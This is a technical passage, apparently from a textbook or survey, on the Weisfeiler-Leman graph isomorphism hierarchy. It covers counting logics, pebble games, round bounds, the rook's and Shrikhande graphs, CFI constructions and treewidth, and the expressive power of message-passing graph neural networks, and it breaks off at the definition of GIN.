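The match between colour refinement and the counting logic C₂ extends to every level. k-FWL fails to separate two graphs exactly when the graphs satisfy the same sentences of Cₖ₊₁, the counting logic with k + 1 variable names. C₃ can express that a graph contains a triangle:

∃≥1 x ∃≥1 y ∃≥1 z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(x, z) )

The sentence is true of the two triangles and false of the six-cycle. The extra variable corresponds to the vertex w in the update rule. A k-tuple gives values to k variables, and a counting phrase such as "there are at least p vertices w" uses one more. The rest of the formula can then refer to any k of the k + 1 vertices. Similarly, k-FWL looks up the colours of the tuples v[w/i], each of which replaces one vertex of v with w.

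Reusing names takes C₃ much further than three vertices. This formula states that a walk of four edges leads from x to y:

∃≥1 z ( E(x, z) ∧ ∃≥1 x ( E(z, x) ∧ ∃≥1 z ( E(x, z) ∧ E(z, y) ) ) )

The formula moves x and z along the walk in turns while y stays at the far end. Its quantifiers are nested three deep, but two levels are enough if the outer quantifier picks the midpoint of the walk and the inner ones reuse the spare variable for the midpoint of each half. Each further level doubles the length of walk that a formula can describe. The depth of nesting corresponds to the number of rounds, so after t rounds of 2-FWL a pair's colour determines its distance if that distance is at most 2ᵗ. On a path of 100 vertices, seven rounds determine the distance between every two vertices, whereas colour refinement needs 49 rounds to settle.

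### The bijective pebble game

Lauri Hella's bijective pebble game turns the same comparison into a contest between two players, called Spoiler and Duplicator. Spoiler tries to show that two graphs differ, and Duplicator tries to hide it. To match k-FWL, they play with k + 1 pairs of pebbles. If the graphs have different numbers of vertices, Spoiler wins at once. Otherwise each move has three steps:

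1. Spoiler picks up a pair of pebbles, either an unused pair or one already on the graphs.
2. Duplicator chooses a one-to-one map f from all the vertices of one graph onto those of the other.
3. Spoiler puts one pebble of the pair on a vertex v of the first graph and its partner on f(v) in the second.

Spoiler wins if two pebbles in one graph now lie on the same vertex and their partners do not, or if two pebbles lie on adjacent vertices and their partners do not. In labelled graphs, Spoiler also wins if a pebble and its partner lie on vertices with different labels. Duplicator wins if Spoiler never does. k-FWL separates two graphs exactly when Spoiler can force a win.

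We play the game on the six-cycle and the two triangles with three pairs of pebbles. The vertices of the cycle are 1 to 6 in order, and those of the triangles are a, b, c and d, e, f. All vertices of each graph are alike, so we can assume that the opening move puts the first pair on 1 and a.

Duplicator's next map must send 1 to a, and the neighbours of 1, which are 2 and 6, to the neighbours of a, which are b and c. Otherwise Spoiler wins immediately by pebbling a vertex that the map sends to the wrong place. Suppose the map sends 2 to b, and Spoiler puts the second pair of pebbles on 2 and b. Duplicator's next map must then match c, which is adjacent to both a and b, with a vertex adjacent to both 1 and 2. The cycle has no such vertex, so Spoiler puts the third pair on c and its partner and wins.

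With two pairs of pebbles, Duplicator can survive forever. After Spoiler picks up a pair, at most one remains, on vertices v and v′. Duplicator maps v to v′, the two neighbours of v to the two neighbours of v′, and the other three vertices to the other three. Wherever Spoiler puts the free pair, the pebbled vertices are related in the same way in both graphs. This proves again that colour refinement cannot separate the graphs.

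The game is often the easiest way to prove by hand that a test fails to distinguish two graphs, because one good strategy for Duplicator covers all rounds. Duplicator must map every vertex before Spoiler chooses, and this rule accounts for the counting in the logic. If five vertices of one graph have some property and only four of the other do, every one-to-one map sends at least one of the five to a vertex without it, and Spoiler can choose that vertex.

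### Time and memory

Both versions store nᵏ colours. In one round, k-FWL looks up k colours for each of n vertices w and each of nᵏ tuples, which makes k·nᵏ⁺¹ look-ups. k-WL can manage with k·nᵏ, because tuples that differ only in position i have the same multiset for that position and the program needs to build it only once. For a graph with 100 vertices, this gives:

| n = 100 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
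|---|---|---|---|
| Colours stored | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Look-ups per round, k-WL | at most 9,900 | 20,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Look-ups per round, k-FWL | at most 9,900 | 2,000,000 | 300,000,000 |

The k = 1 figures are for colour refinement on a graph in which every vertex is adjacent to every other. Colour refinement on a molecule of 100 atoms would need only a few hundred look-ups.

Tests of equal strength lie on a diagonal of this table. 2-FWL and 3-WL take a similar number of look-ups a round (two and three million), but 3-WL stores a hundred times as many colours. 2-FWL is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether tests of this strength can tell two graphs apart.

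Neural networks that imitate these tests need more memory than the tests themselves, because they store a vector for each tuple instead of a single number. If each vector has 64 four-byte numbers, one layer takes about 26 kilobytes for the vertices of a 100-vertex graph, 2.6 megabytes for the pairs and 256 megabytes for the triples. Doubling the number of vertices multiplies the memory for triples by eight. Training usually requires storing the vectors of every layer for many graphs at once.

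As with colour refinement, a good implementation recolours only what a previous split may have affected. *Temporal Exploration and Rendezvous via Weisfeiler-Leman Colorings* gives a time bound of O(n³ log n) for a complete run of 2-FWL, and the corresponding bound for any fixed k is O(nᵏ⁺¹ log n). For 100 vertices, ignoring constants, that is about 6.6 million steps for k = 2 and 660 million for k = 3. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k, but it becomes quasipolynomial when k grows like log n, as it does in Babai's isomorphism algorithm.

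In practice this limits the higher tests to small graphs. On a graph with a million vertices, 2-FWL has to colour a trillion pairs, which takes four terabytes of memory at four bytes per colour. By contrast, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs*, computed stable colourings for colour refinement on web-scale graphs with more than 30 billion edges. Their method ran on graphics processors up to a hundred times faster than programs for ordinary processors.

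### How many rounds

k-FWL runs for at most nᵏ − 1 rounds because it colours nᵏ tuples, by the same argument that limits colour refinement to n − 1 rounds. For 2-FWL, Sandra Kiefer and Pascal Schweitzer lowered this limit from about n² to O(n²/log n), and in 2019 Moritz Lichter, Ilia Ponomarenko and Schweitzer lowered it to O(n log n). Martin Fürer had shown in 2001 that some graphs need a number of rounds proportional to n.

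In September 2026 Döring and Neuen closed the gap between those bounds, up to a constant factor, by proving that 2-FWL stabilises after at most 5(n − 1) rounds. For 100 vertices this is 495 rounds, compared with 9,999 from the simple argument. Because 2-FWL matches the logic C₃, the result also implies that any property of n-vertex graphs expressible in C₃ has a C₃ formula with quantifiers nested at most 5(n − 1) deep.

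Their proof, like the one from 2019, translates colours into matrices. For each colour c, let M_c be the n × n matrix with a 1 in row v and column w if the pair (v, w) has colour c, and a 0 otherwise. The entry of the product M_c M_d in row v and column w is the number of vertices x such that (v, x) has colour c and (x, w) has colour d, and the next colour of (v, w) encodes exactly these numbers. So if each round's space consists of all linear combinations of that round's colour matrices, the next round's space contains every product of two matrices from the current one.

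The six-cycle and the two triangles illustrate this. Let A be the adjacency matrix, which is also the matrix of colour A. For the two triangles, A² = 2I + A, where I is the identity matrix. This product is already in the starting space, so 2-FWL on the two triangles alone never splits a class. For the six-cycle, A² has a 1 for pairs of vertices at distance two and a 0 for pairs at distance three, though both kinds of pair start with colour N. The product lies outside the starting space, so the first round splits N in two.

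The space grows in every round until the colouring is stable. Since the space of all n × n matrices has dimension n², this alone would again allow about n² rounds. Döring and Neuen obtain a linear bound using the algebra the matrices generate, which is everything that can be built from them by addition, multiplication and scaling. By a classical theorem, such an algebra consists, after a suitable change of coordinates, of independent square blocks along the diagonal, some of which may be copies of each other. The block sizes, copies included, add up to n.

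The proof splits the longest possible sequence of spaces at the last point where the algebra is still smaller than the set of all n × n matrices. Before the split, each block behaves like a smaller instance of the same problem, so by induction it accounts for a number of rounds at most proportional to its size. If there are k different blocks, combining them adds at most k − 1 rounds. After the split, the length of the available products doubles every round. By a theorem of Azaria Paz, products of at most n²/2 matrices are enough to produce all n × n matrices, so the sequence ends after about 2 log₂ n more rounds.

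If that logarithm recurred at every level of the induction, the total would be O(n log n), the bound from 2019. This can happen only when one block is larger than n/2, since smaller blocks shrink the problem quickly. For a large block of size β, Döring and Neuen prove that the last stage takes at most 1 + log₂(2(n − β)) rounds, where n − β is the size of the part outside the block. This bound is small when β is close to n, and the total over all levels is at most 5(n − 1).

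For k of 3 or more, Grohe, Lichter and Neuen (2023), in *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, proved an upper bound of O(k·nᵏ⁻¹ log n) rounds for k-FWL, the first improvement on nᵏ − 1. Döring and Neuen reduce it to O(nᵏ⁻¹/(k − 2)! + nᵏ⁻²) with a simpler argument. They fix the first k − 2 entries of the tuples and track only the last two, which gives a sequence of colourings of pairs that can change at most 5(n − 1) times. There are nᵏ⁻² ways to fix the entries, but reordering them gives nothing new, which accounts for the factorial. A round may also split classes without changing any of these colourings, but only O(nᵏ⁻²) times.

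With constants included, their bound for 3-FWL on 100 vertices is 49,800 rounds, compared with 999,999 from the simple argument. The true maximum may be much lower, because the best known lower bound for fixed k grows only like n to the power k/2. A substantially better upper bound would have to use some other property of k-FWL, because some sequences of colourings that satisfy all the properties used in the proof are about as long as the current bound allows.

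Running 495 full rounds of 2-FWL on 100 vertices would take about a billion look-ups, but a good implementation needs only the roughly 6.6 million steps estimated above. As with colour refinement, the number of rounds matters less for running time than for the depth of a neural network that imitates the test. For a molecule with 30 atoms, 145 layers are always enough to reproduce 2-FWL, but Fürer's graphs show that no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size.

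Most graphs in chemistry should need far fewer rounds. Döring and Neuen point to earlier proofs that O(log n) rounds of k-FWL, for some constant k, give a complete isomorphism test for planar graphs, and the graphs of most molecules are planar. A shallow network on tuples could therefore tell these graphs apart in principle, although the constant k may require more memory than is available.

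## Graphs that defeat the higher-dimensional tests

Colour refinement fails on regular graphs because all their vertices have the same number of neighbours. 2-FWL also counts the common neighbours of each pair of vertices, which is enough to separate most regular graphs. It fails when those counts do not vary either. For every higher level of the hierarchy, a construction from 1992 gives a pair of graphs that the test cannot tell apart.

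### Strongly regular graphs

A strongly regular graph has n vertices with d neighbours each. Any two adjacent vertices have exactly λ common neighbours, and any two different non-adjacent vertices have exactly μ. The notation srg(n, d, λ, μ) lists the four numbers.

To recolour a pair (u, v) of different vertices, 2-FWL goes through all vertices w and records how each is related to u and to v. In a strongly regular graph, the four parameters determine the result:

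| Vertices w | If u and v are adjacent | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| u and v themselves | 2 | 2 |
| Others adjacent to both | λ | μ |
| Others adjacent to u only | d − 1 − λ | d − μ |
| Others adjacent to v only | d − 1 − λ | d − μ |
| Others adjacent to neither | n − 2d + λ | n − 2 − 2d + μ |

For a pair (u, u), the test counts u itself, d neighbours and n − 1 − d non-neighbours. All pairs that start with the same colour therefore receive the same new colour, so no class ever splits. The sizes of the three classes, n, nd and n(n − 1 − d), also depend only on the parameters. So 2-FWL, and therefore 3-WL, cannot separate any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

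### The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph

The standard example is a pair of graphs with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2). The vertices of both are the squares of a 4×4 board. In the rook's graph, two squares are adjacent if they share a row or a column. In the Shrikhande graph, the board wraps around at its edges, and each square is adjacent to the four squares that share a side with it and the two next to it along one fixed diagonal direction. With coordinates modulo 4, the neighbours of (0, 0) are (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 3).

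In the rook's graph, the common neighbours of two squares in the same row are the other two squares of that row. If two squares share neither row nor column, their common neighbours are the other two corners of the rectangle they define. So λ and μ are both 2, and a similar check shows that the Shrikhande graph has the same values.

2-FWL cannot distinguish the two graphs, but they differ in how the six neighbours of a vertex are connected. Since λ = 2, each neighbour is adjacent to exactly two of the others, so the six form either a six-cycle or two triangles. Colour refinement cannot distinguish these two arrangements. The neighbours form two triangles in the rook's graph, one from the row and one from the column, and a six-cycle in the Shrikhande graph, in the order listed above for (0, 0).

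A 4-clique is a set of four mutually adjacent vertices. Any 4-clique containing v needs a triangle among the neighbours of v, so the Shrikhande graph has none. The rook's graph has eight, which are its four rows and four columns. A formula in the counting logic C₄ can express the existence of a 4-clique by using one variable for each vertex, so 3-FWL separates the two graphs. In the machine-learning numbering, 3-WL does not separate them, but 4-WL does.

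2-FWL also misses a difference within the Shrikhande graph. The non-adjacent squares (0, 0) and (2, 0) have the common neighbours (1, 0) and (3, 0), which are not adjacent. The non-adjacent squares (0, 0) and (2, 1) have the common neighbours (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are adjacent. So no symmetry of the graph maps one pair to the other, but 2-FWL gives both pairs the same colour. *All polyhedral graphs with at most 16 vertices are Schurian* (Reh, 2026) reports that no graph with fewer than 16 vertices has pairs that 2-FWL colours the same although no symmetry maps one to the other.

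Brouwer's *Shrikhande graph* credits Sharad-Chandra Shrikhande with a proof published in 1959 that only two graphs have the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2). Other parameters allow many more graphs, and test sets for trained models use these graphs.

### Building a pair for any level

Strongly regular graphs stop 2-FWL, but they do not show that higher levels fail too. Before 1992 it was an open question whether four variables, and so 3-FWL, were enough to identify every graph. Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that no fixed number is enough, with a method that turns one graph into a pair of very similar ones. Roberson (2022), in *Oddomorphisms and homomorphism indistinguishability over graphs of bounded degree*, uses a simplified version of these CFI graphs:

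1. Choose a connected base graph B.
2. Replace each vertex v of B by a gadget. The gadget has one vertex (v, S) for every set S that contains an even number of the edges at v. The empty set counts as even.
3. For each edge e of B between u and v, join (u, S) to (v, T) if S and T agree on e, meaning that both contain e or neither does. Vertices in the same gadget are never adjacent.
4. To obtain the second graph, twist one edge of B by reversing the rule in step 3 for that edge alone, so that (u, S) and (v, T) are adjacent when exactly one of S and T contains it.

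The gadget for a base vertex with d edges has 2ᵈ⁻¹ vertices, one for each even set of those edges. If B is a triangle, every gadget has two vertices and each graph has six. The untwisted graph consists of two triangles, one made of the empty sets and the other of the full sets. The twist cuts both triangles open and joins them into a six-cycle.

A twisted edge is equivalent to one gadget with odd sets in place of even ones. If e is the twisted edge and u is one of its ends, we can switch e in every set S in the gadget of u, removing it if it is there and adding it if it is not. The sets at u then have an odd number of edges, and the ordinary rule of agreement applies to every edge of B, including e. Making the same switch at both ends of an edge moves the oddness from one end to the other, so it does not matter where in B the twist is. Two twists can be moved to the same place, where they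 cancel. *Finite Variable Counting Logics with Restricted Requantification* (2024) states the general rule that two CFI graphs over the same base are isomorphic exactly when their numbers of twisted edges are both even or both odd.

### Why the two graphs are not isomorphic

If we can choose one vertex from each gadget so that the chosen vertices of neighbouring gadgets are always adjacent, then the chosen sets must agree on every edge of B. Together they therefore describe a single set F of edges.

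In the untwisted graph, every vertex of B must then have an even number of edges in F. The empty set and any cycle satisfy this. In the twisted graph, exactly one vertex of B must have an odd number of edges in F. This is impossible because each edge in F is counted at both of its ends, so the counts over all vertices add up to an even number.

This does not quite finish the proof, since an isomorphism might mix up the gadgets. Roberson closes the gap by counting homomorphisms from B into each of the two graphs. A homomorphism is a map that sends edges to edges and may merge vertices. Each one sends every vertex of B to a vertex in some gadget, and forgetting the sets S gives a homomorphism from B to itself. For a fixed homomorphism from B to itself, the maps that lead to it correspond to the solutions of a system of equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The systems for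 the two graphs differ only on the right-hand side, which is all zeros for the untwisted graph. The twisted graph's system therefore has either no solutions or as many as the untwisted graph's. For the homomorphism that leaves every vertex of B in place, the parity argument shows that the twisted graph's system has no solutions. The total is therefore smaller for the twisted graph, so the two graphs are not isomorphic, since isomorphic graphs have equal totals.

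### Four base vertices give the rook and Shrikhande graphs

Let B be the complete graph on four vertices, a, b, c and d. Each base vertex has three edges and so four even sets: the empty set and three sets of two edges. Both CFI graphs therefore have 16 vertices.

Each vertex (v, S) has two neighbours in each of the other three gadgets, because half of the four sets there agree with S on the connecting edge. Its degree is therefore 6. Common neighbours come in two cases:

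- **Two vertices in the same gadget**, (v, S) and (v, T), are not adjacent. S and T differ on exactly two of the three edges at v. Only the gadget at the end of the third edge can contain common neighbours, and it contains two.
- **Two vertices in different gadgets**, (u, S) and (v, T), can have common neighbours only in the other two gadgets. In each of these, S determines whether the neighbour's set contains one edge and T determines whether it contains another. Parity then settles the third edge, which leaves one vertex per gadget and two in total, whether or not (u, S) and (v, T) are adjacent.

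Both λ and μ are 2. The counts are the same if one gadget has odd sets, so both CFI graphs are srg(16, 6, 2, 2).

A 4-clique must contain one vertex from each gadget, so the 4-cliques are exactly the choices in the parity argument. The twisted graph has no 4-cliques, while the untwisted graph has one for each set F of edges of B with an even number of edges at every vertex. There are eight such sets: the empty set, the four triangles and the three four-cycles. Each four-cycle omits two edges that share no vertex.

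These eight cliques are the rows and columns of a board. In the table, the empty set and the four-cycles give the rows, and the triangles give the columns. An entry such as "b: bc, bd" stands for the vertex (b, {bc, bd}).

| | Triangle bcd | Triangle acd | Triangle abd | Triangle abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | a: none | b: none | c: none | d: none |
| Four-cycle without ab, cd | b: bc, bd | a: ac, ad | d: ad, bd | c: ac, bc |
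| Four-cycle without ac, bd | c: bc, cd | d: ad, cd | a: ab, ad | b: ab, bc |
| Four-cycle without ad, bc | d: bd, cd | c: ac, cd | b: ab, bd | a: ab, ac |

Each of the 16 vertices occurs once. Each is adjacent to the other three in its row and the other three in its column. These are all six of its neighbours, so the untwisted graph is the rook's graph. The twisted graph has the same parameters but no 4-clique, so by Shrikhande's theorem it is the Shrikhande graph.

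### How the base graph sets the level

The pebble game shows which level separates a CFI pair. Suppose the twist is an odd gadget at a base vertex t. For any path in B from t to another vertex t′, Duplicator can toggle the path's edges in the sets at each vertex along it. Each interior vertex has two path edges, so its sets keep their parity, while the sets at t and t′ change parity. This moves the twist to t′ and leaves the gadgets off the path unchanged. Duplicator can therefore keep the twist away from the pebbles as long as some path avoids the gadgets they lie on.

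This is a pursuit game on B, in which the pebbles are cops and the twist is a robber. The robber can run any distance along the edges but cannot pass through a vertex occupied by a cop. On the complete graph with four vertices, three cops never catch the robber, because whenever one lifts off to land on the robber's vertex, the robber runs to the vertex that cop left. Four cops can win by occupying every vertex. The game for k-FWL has k + 1 pairs of pebbles, so 2-FWL cannot tell the rook and Shrikhande graphs apart but 3-FWL can, as the clique count also showed.

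Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved that k + 1 cops can catch the robber exactly when B has treewidth at most k. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is defined by covering the graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree so that every edge lies inside some bag and the bags containing any given vertex form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in an arrangement that makes this size as small as possible. It is 1 for a tree with at least one edge, 2 for a cycle and m − 1 for a complete graph on m vertices. *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* (2024) gives the resulting rule that, for k of 3 or more, k-FWL separates the CFI pair over B exactly when B has treewidth at most k.

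| Base graph | Treewidth | Vertices in each CFI graph | Weakest test that separates the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 6 | 2-FWL (3-WL) |
| Complete graph on 4 vertices | 3 | 16 | 3-FWL (4-WL) |
| Complete graph on 5 vertices | 4 | 40 | 4-FWL (5-WL) |
| Complete graph on 6 vertices | 5 | 96 | 5-FWL (6-WL) |

Complete graphs are inefficient bases because each extra vertex doubles the size of every gadget. If every vertex in the base has three neighbours, each gadget needs only four vertices. Some such graphs, called expanders, are so well connected that their treewidth grows in proportion to their size. Hordan, Dym and Seppelt (2026), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them*, use bases with 2m vertices and treewidth at least m/12 − 1. The resulting CFI graphs have n = 8m vertices, so separating them requires at least level n/96 − 1.

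A graph's Weisfeiler-Leman dimension is the lowest k at which k-FWL separates it from every graph not isomorphic to it. *An Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension* (2024) gives a slightly higher lower bound, with some n-vertex graphs of dimension at least about 0.0105n for every large n. *Bounding the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees* (2024) proves that the dimension never exceeds about n/4. The gap between these bounds has little practical importance, because k-FWL would need far too much computation at either value. For a graph with 9,600 vertices, n/96 is 100, and 100-FWL would have to colour about 10³⁹⁸ tuples.

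Cai and colleagues showed that the linear bound holds even if the vertices are labelled and no label occurs more than four times in a graph. For example, if every base vertex has three neighbours, each vertex of the constructed graph can be labelled with the name of its gadget. The labels reveal the whole base graph but not whether there is a twist. If no label occurs more than three times, three variables are enough, so 2-FWL identifies the graph.

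### Where a fixed level is enough

The graphs in these constructions are unusual, and for many natural classes a single level of the hierarchy distinguishes all non-isomorphic graphs. 2-FWL is enough for almost all regular graphs, and 3-FWL is enough for all planar graphs. Döring and Neuen add that for every class with an excluded minor, some fixed level identifies every graph in the class.

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph are among the rare regular graphs that 2-FWL fails to identify. The results for planar graphs and graphs with excluded minors hold for every graph in those classes.

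Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer (2017), in *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Planar Graphs is at most 3*, lowered the bound for planar graphs from 14 to 3. The main part of their proof concerns planar graphs that stay connected when any two vertices are removed. Apart from a few exceptions that 2-FWL handles, each such graph has two vertices that, once given unique colours, let colour refinement give every other vertex a unique colour. 3-FWL can reproduce this by keeping those two vertices fixed in two entries of a triple and using the third entry to carry out colour refinement.

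Nobody knows whether any planar graph needs 3-FWL. Reh looked for a counterexample among the polyhedral graphs, the planar graphs formed by the corners and edges of convex solids. An earlier theorem by Li, Ponomarenko and Zeman says that 2-FWL identifies a polyhedral graph if its final colour classes of pairs match the graph's symmetries (in the Shrikhande graph, they don't). Reh's program checked all 413,024,847,068 polyhedral graphs with at most 16 vertices and found that the classes match in every one. At 16 vertices, colour refinement alone settled 99.99% of the cases by giving every vertex its own colour. Any polyhedral graph that needs 3-FWL must therefore have at least 17 vertices.

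A minor of a graph is any graph you can get from it by deleting vertices, deleting edges, or contracting edges, which merges their two ends. Planar graphs, for example, never have the complete graph on five vertices as a minor. The theorem about excluded minors is very general, but Grohe and Kiefer (2019), in *A Linear Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension*, call the levels that follow from it "astronomic". They prove much better bounds for graphs that fit on a given surface without crossing edges. For a torus, the surface of a ring, their bound is 7-FWL. This bound is not exact for every graph, since the Shrikhande graph fits on a torus and 3-FWL identifies it.

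Bounding the treewidth of the graph itself, rather than that of the base of a CFI pair, also gives a fixed level that is enough to identify the graph. *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm to Decompose Graphs* (2019) shows that k-FWL identifies all graphs of treewidth at most k, and that identifying all of them requires a level of at least k/2 − 3, rounded up. The required level therefore grows with the treewidth, though perhaps only half as fast.

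### Easy pairs at high levels

If some fixed level k distinguishes all non-isomorphic graphs in a class, then the class has a polynomial-time isomorphism test, because k-FWL runs in polynomial time. The converse is false. In May 2026 Hordan and colleagues proved that every level fails to distinguish some non-isomorphic graphs with a simple spectrum, although a cubic-time algorithm decides isomorphism for all such graphs.

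The spectrum of a graph is the list of eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix A, the numbers t for which some non-zero vector x, called an eigenvector, satisfies Ax = tx. A graph with n vertices has n eigenvalues, counted with repetitions, and its spectrum is simple if no value repeats. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph both have the eigenvalue 6 once, 2 six times and −2 nine times, so their spectra are far from simple.

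A simple spectrum makes isomorphism easier to test because each eigenvalue has only one eigenvector of length 1, up to a change of sign. An isomorphism must send each eigenvector of the first graph to the matching eigenvector of the second or to its negative. The algorithm therefore only has to find a consistent choice of signs, which is much easier than searching through all renamings of the vertices.

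CFI graphs over three-neighbour bases always have repeated eigenvalues, so Hordan and colleagues could not use them directly. They encoded each CFI graph as a square matrix of whole numbers with perpendicular columns, and used these columns as the eigenvectors of a new graph. They could then give each column a different eigenvalue. A large enough eigenvalue for the column of ones makes every entry of the new adjacency matrix a non-negative whole number. The new graphs are therefore multigraphs, in which two vertices may have several edges between them. The tests still cannot detect the twist, because each entry depends only on information that the tests could already compute from the CFI graphs.

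This left open whether the failure depended on multiple edges. Maehara showed that it does not in *Distinguishing graphs with simple spectrum by homomorphism counts* (October 2026), using ordinary graphs in which no vertex has more than six neighbours. Maehara started from CFI graphs and attached a small tree to every vertex. Vertices in the same gadget receive copies of the same tree, so the trees give no information about the twist. Suitable trees remove all the repeated eigenvalues. The two graphs in each pair still have the same spectrum, so a model that sees only the eigenvalues cannot separate them either. The eigenvectors contain the information needed to separate them, and Hordan and colleagues also describe a way to pass it to a neural network.

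CFI pairs are easy for other algorithms too. Once the gadgets are known, a program can test whether a graph has a twist by using a system of equations in 0 and 1, with one equation for each gadget. Adding all the equations cancels every unknown and leaves either 0 = 0 or 0 = 1. A program can do this in a single pass, whereas k-FWL can only combine information from k + 1 vertices at a time. Eugene Luks also proved in 1982 that isomorphism can be decided in polynomial time for graphs with any fixed limit on the number of neighbours per vertex. His result covers Maehara's graphs and the CFI graphs over three-neighbour bases.

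A pair's level can also depend on how a program represents the graphs. The line graph of G has a vertex for every edge of G, and two of its vertices are adjacent if the edges share an endpoint. Yang (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* that 3-WL separates the line graphs of the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, although it cannot separate the graphs themselves. Two edges of G that share no endpoint have four common neighbours in the line graph exactly when their four endpoints form a 4-clique. Each 4-clique contains six ordered pairs of such edges, so one round of 2-FWL on the line graphs finds 48 ordered pairs for the rook's graph and none for the Shrikhande graph.

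Running 3-WL on line graphs separates some pairs that 4-WL on the original graphs misses, and misses others that 4-WL separates. Yang gives a pair, built from the complete graph on five vertices by a parity construction, that only the line-graph test separates. Only 4-WL separates another pair, which comes from two systems of triples on 13 points. A model that separates a pair on which 4-WL fails may therefore miss other pairs that 4-WL separates.

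## Proving how much a message-passing network can tell apart

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) both compare message-passing networks with colour refinement. They first appeared online in October 2018 and were published in 2019. Each proves an upper bound, that the networks separate no more than colour refinement does, and a lower bound, that networks with suitable layers and weights separate just as much.

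### Equal colours force equal vectors

The upper bound applies to a network with any AGGREGATE, UPDATE and READOUT functions and any weights. It follows from the claim that, when the network and colour refinement run on the same two graphs, two vertices with the same colour after t rounds have the same vector after t layers. The vertices may lie in the same graph or in different ones.

The proof is by induction. Before the first layer, the claim holds because the starting colour and the starting vector both encode the vertex's label and nothing else. Suppose it holds after t layers, and let v and w have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the recolouring rule, v and w had the same colour after t rounds, and we can pair off their neighbours so that the two in each pair did too. By assumption, v and w had equal vectors after t layers, and so did the neighbours in each pair. AGGREGATE therefore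 receives the same multiset for v as for w, so UPDATE receives the same inputs and the new vectors are equal.

If colour refinement fails to separate two graphs, their node colours form the same multiset in every round. Their node vectors then form the same multiset after every layer, so READOUT gives both graphs the same output.

The argument holds for any weights, and even for functions that no neural network could compute. It assumes that the starting vectors contain only the labels, that all vertices use the same functions, and that a layer's only inputs are a vertex's own vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors. Most stronger architectures violate one of these assumptions.

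The claim also applies to individual vertices. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made of a triangle and a separate square, in which no message-passing network can tell the triangle's vertices from the square's.

### Different colours need injective functions

A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Xu and colleagues proved that a network matches colour refinement if its AGGREGATE, UPDATE and READOUT functions are all injective and it has enough layers. The induction now shows that nodes with different colours have different vectors. If v and w have different colours after t + 1 rounds, then either their old colours differed or the multisets of their neighbours' old colours did. By the induction hypothesis, either their old vectors or the multisets of their neighbours' old vectors also differed, so injective AGGREGATE and UPDATE functions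 give v and w different new vectors. Once the colour counts of two graphs differ, their multisets of vectors differ too, and an injective READOUT gives the graphs different outputs.

The remaining question is whether a neural network can compute an injective function of a multiset. The usual choices, the maximum, the mean and the sum, each give the same result for some pair of different multisets:

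| Multisets | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Sum of 10⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {{1, 1, 2}} and {{1, 2}} | 2 and 2 | 1.33 and 1.5 | 4 and 3 | 0.21 and 0.11 |
| {{1, 2}} and {{1, 1, 2, 2}} | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 6 | 0.11 and 0.22 |
| {{1, 3}} and {{2, 2}} | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0.101 and 0.02 |

The last column separates all three pairs because it replaces every value x by 10⁻ˣ before adding. The first decimal place gives the number of ones, the second gives the number of twos, and so on, so 0.21 stands for two ones and one two. This works as long as no value occurs more than nine times. More generally, if the possible values can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every multiset has fewer than N elements, Xu and colleagues replace the value numbered z by N⁻ᶻ, which gives different multisets different sums.

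Embedding the values first does not make the maximum or the mean injective. Under any embedding f, the multisets {1, 1, 2} and {1, 2} have the same maximum, and {1, 2} and {1, 1, 2, 2} have the same mean. With the best possible embedding, the maximum determines which values occur, the mean determines their proportions, and the sum determines how often each one occurs.

On unlabelled graphs, a network that aggregates neighbours by maximum or mean cannot tell any vertices apart. All vertices start with the same vector, and the mean or maximum of identical vectors is that vector, so all vertices still share one vector after every layer. Such a network cannot separate 2-methylpentane from 3-methylpentane, although colour refinement needs only two rounds to do so.

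Xu and colleagues observed this failure on graphs of Reddit discussions, where vertices are users and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. Every vertex had the same input. Networks that took means did no better than guessing, classifying 50.0% of the graphs correctly when there were two equally common classes and 20.0% when there were five. Networks that took sums reached 92.4% and 57.5%. Giving the mean-based networks each vertex's number of neighbours as an input raised their accuracy to 71.2% and 41.3%. The mean does better when vertices have detailed labels that rarely repeat, because the proportions then contain nearly as much information as the counts. Xu and colleagues suggest this is why mean-based networks do well at tasks such as sorting articles by subject.

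### The Graph Isomorphism Network

A layer must also distinguish a vertex's own value from those of its neighbours. If it only added the embedded values, a vertex with value 1 and one neighbour with value 2 would give 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, the same as a vertex with value 2 and one neighbour with value 1. Xu and colleagues multiply the vertex's own embedded value by 1 + ε, which changes the two results to 0.11 + 0.1ε and 0.11 + 0.01ε. Any irrational ε gives different results for vertices whose own values differ. The embedded values are rational, so equal results would require ε times a non-zero rational number to be rational, which is impossible.

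Grohe proves the theorem without irrational numbers, which a computer cannot store exactly, by counting every neighbour twice and the vertex itself once. The vertex's own value is then the only one with an odd count. In the example, this gives 0.12 and 0.21. Counting this way is the same as setting ε to −1/2, up to a factor of two.

The resulting architecture is the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN:

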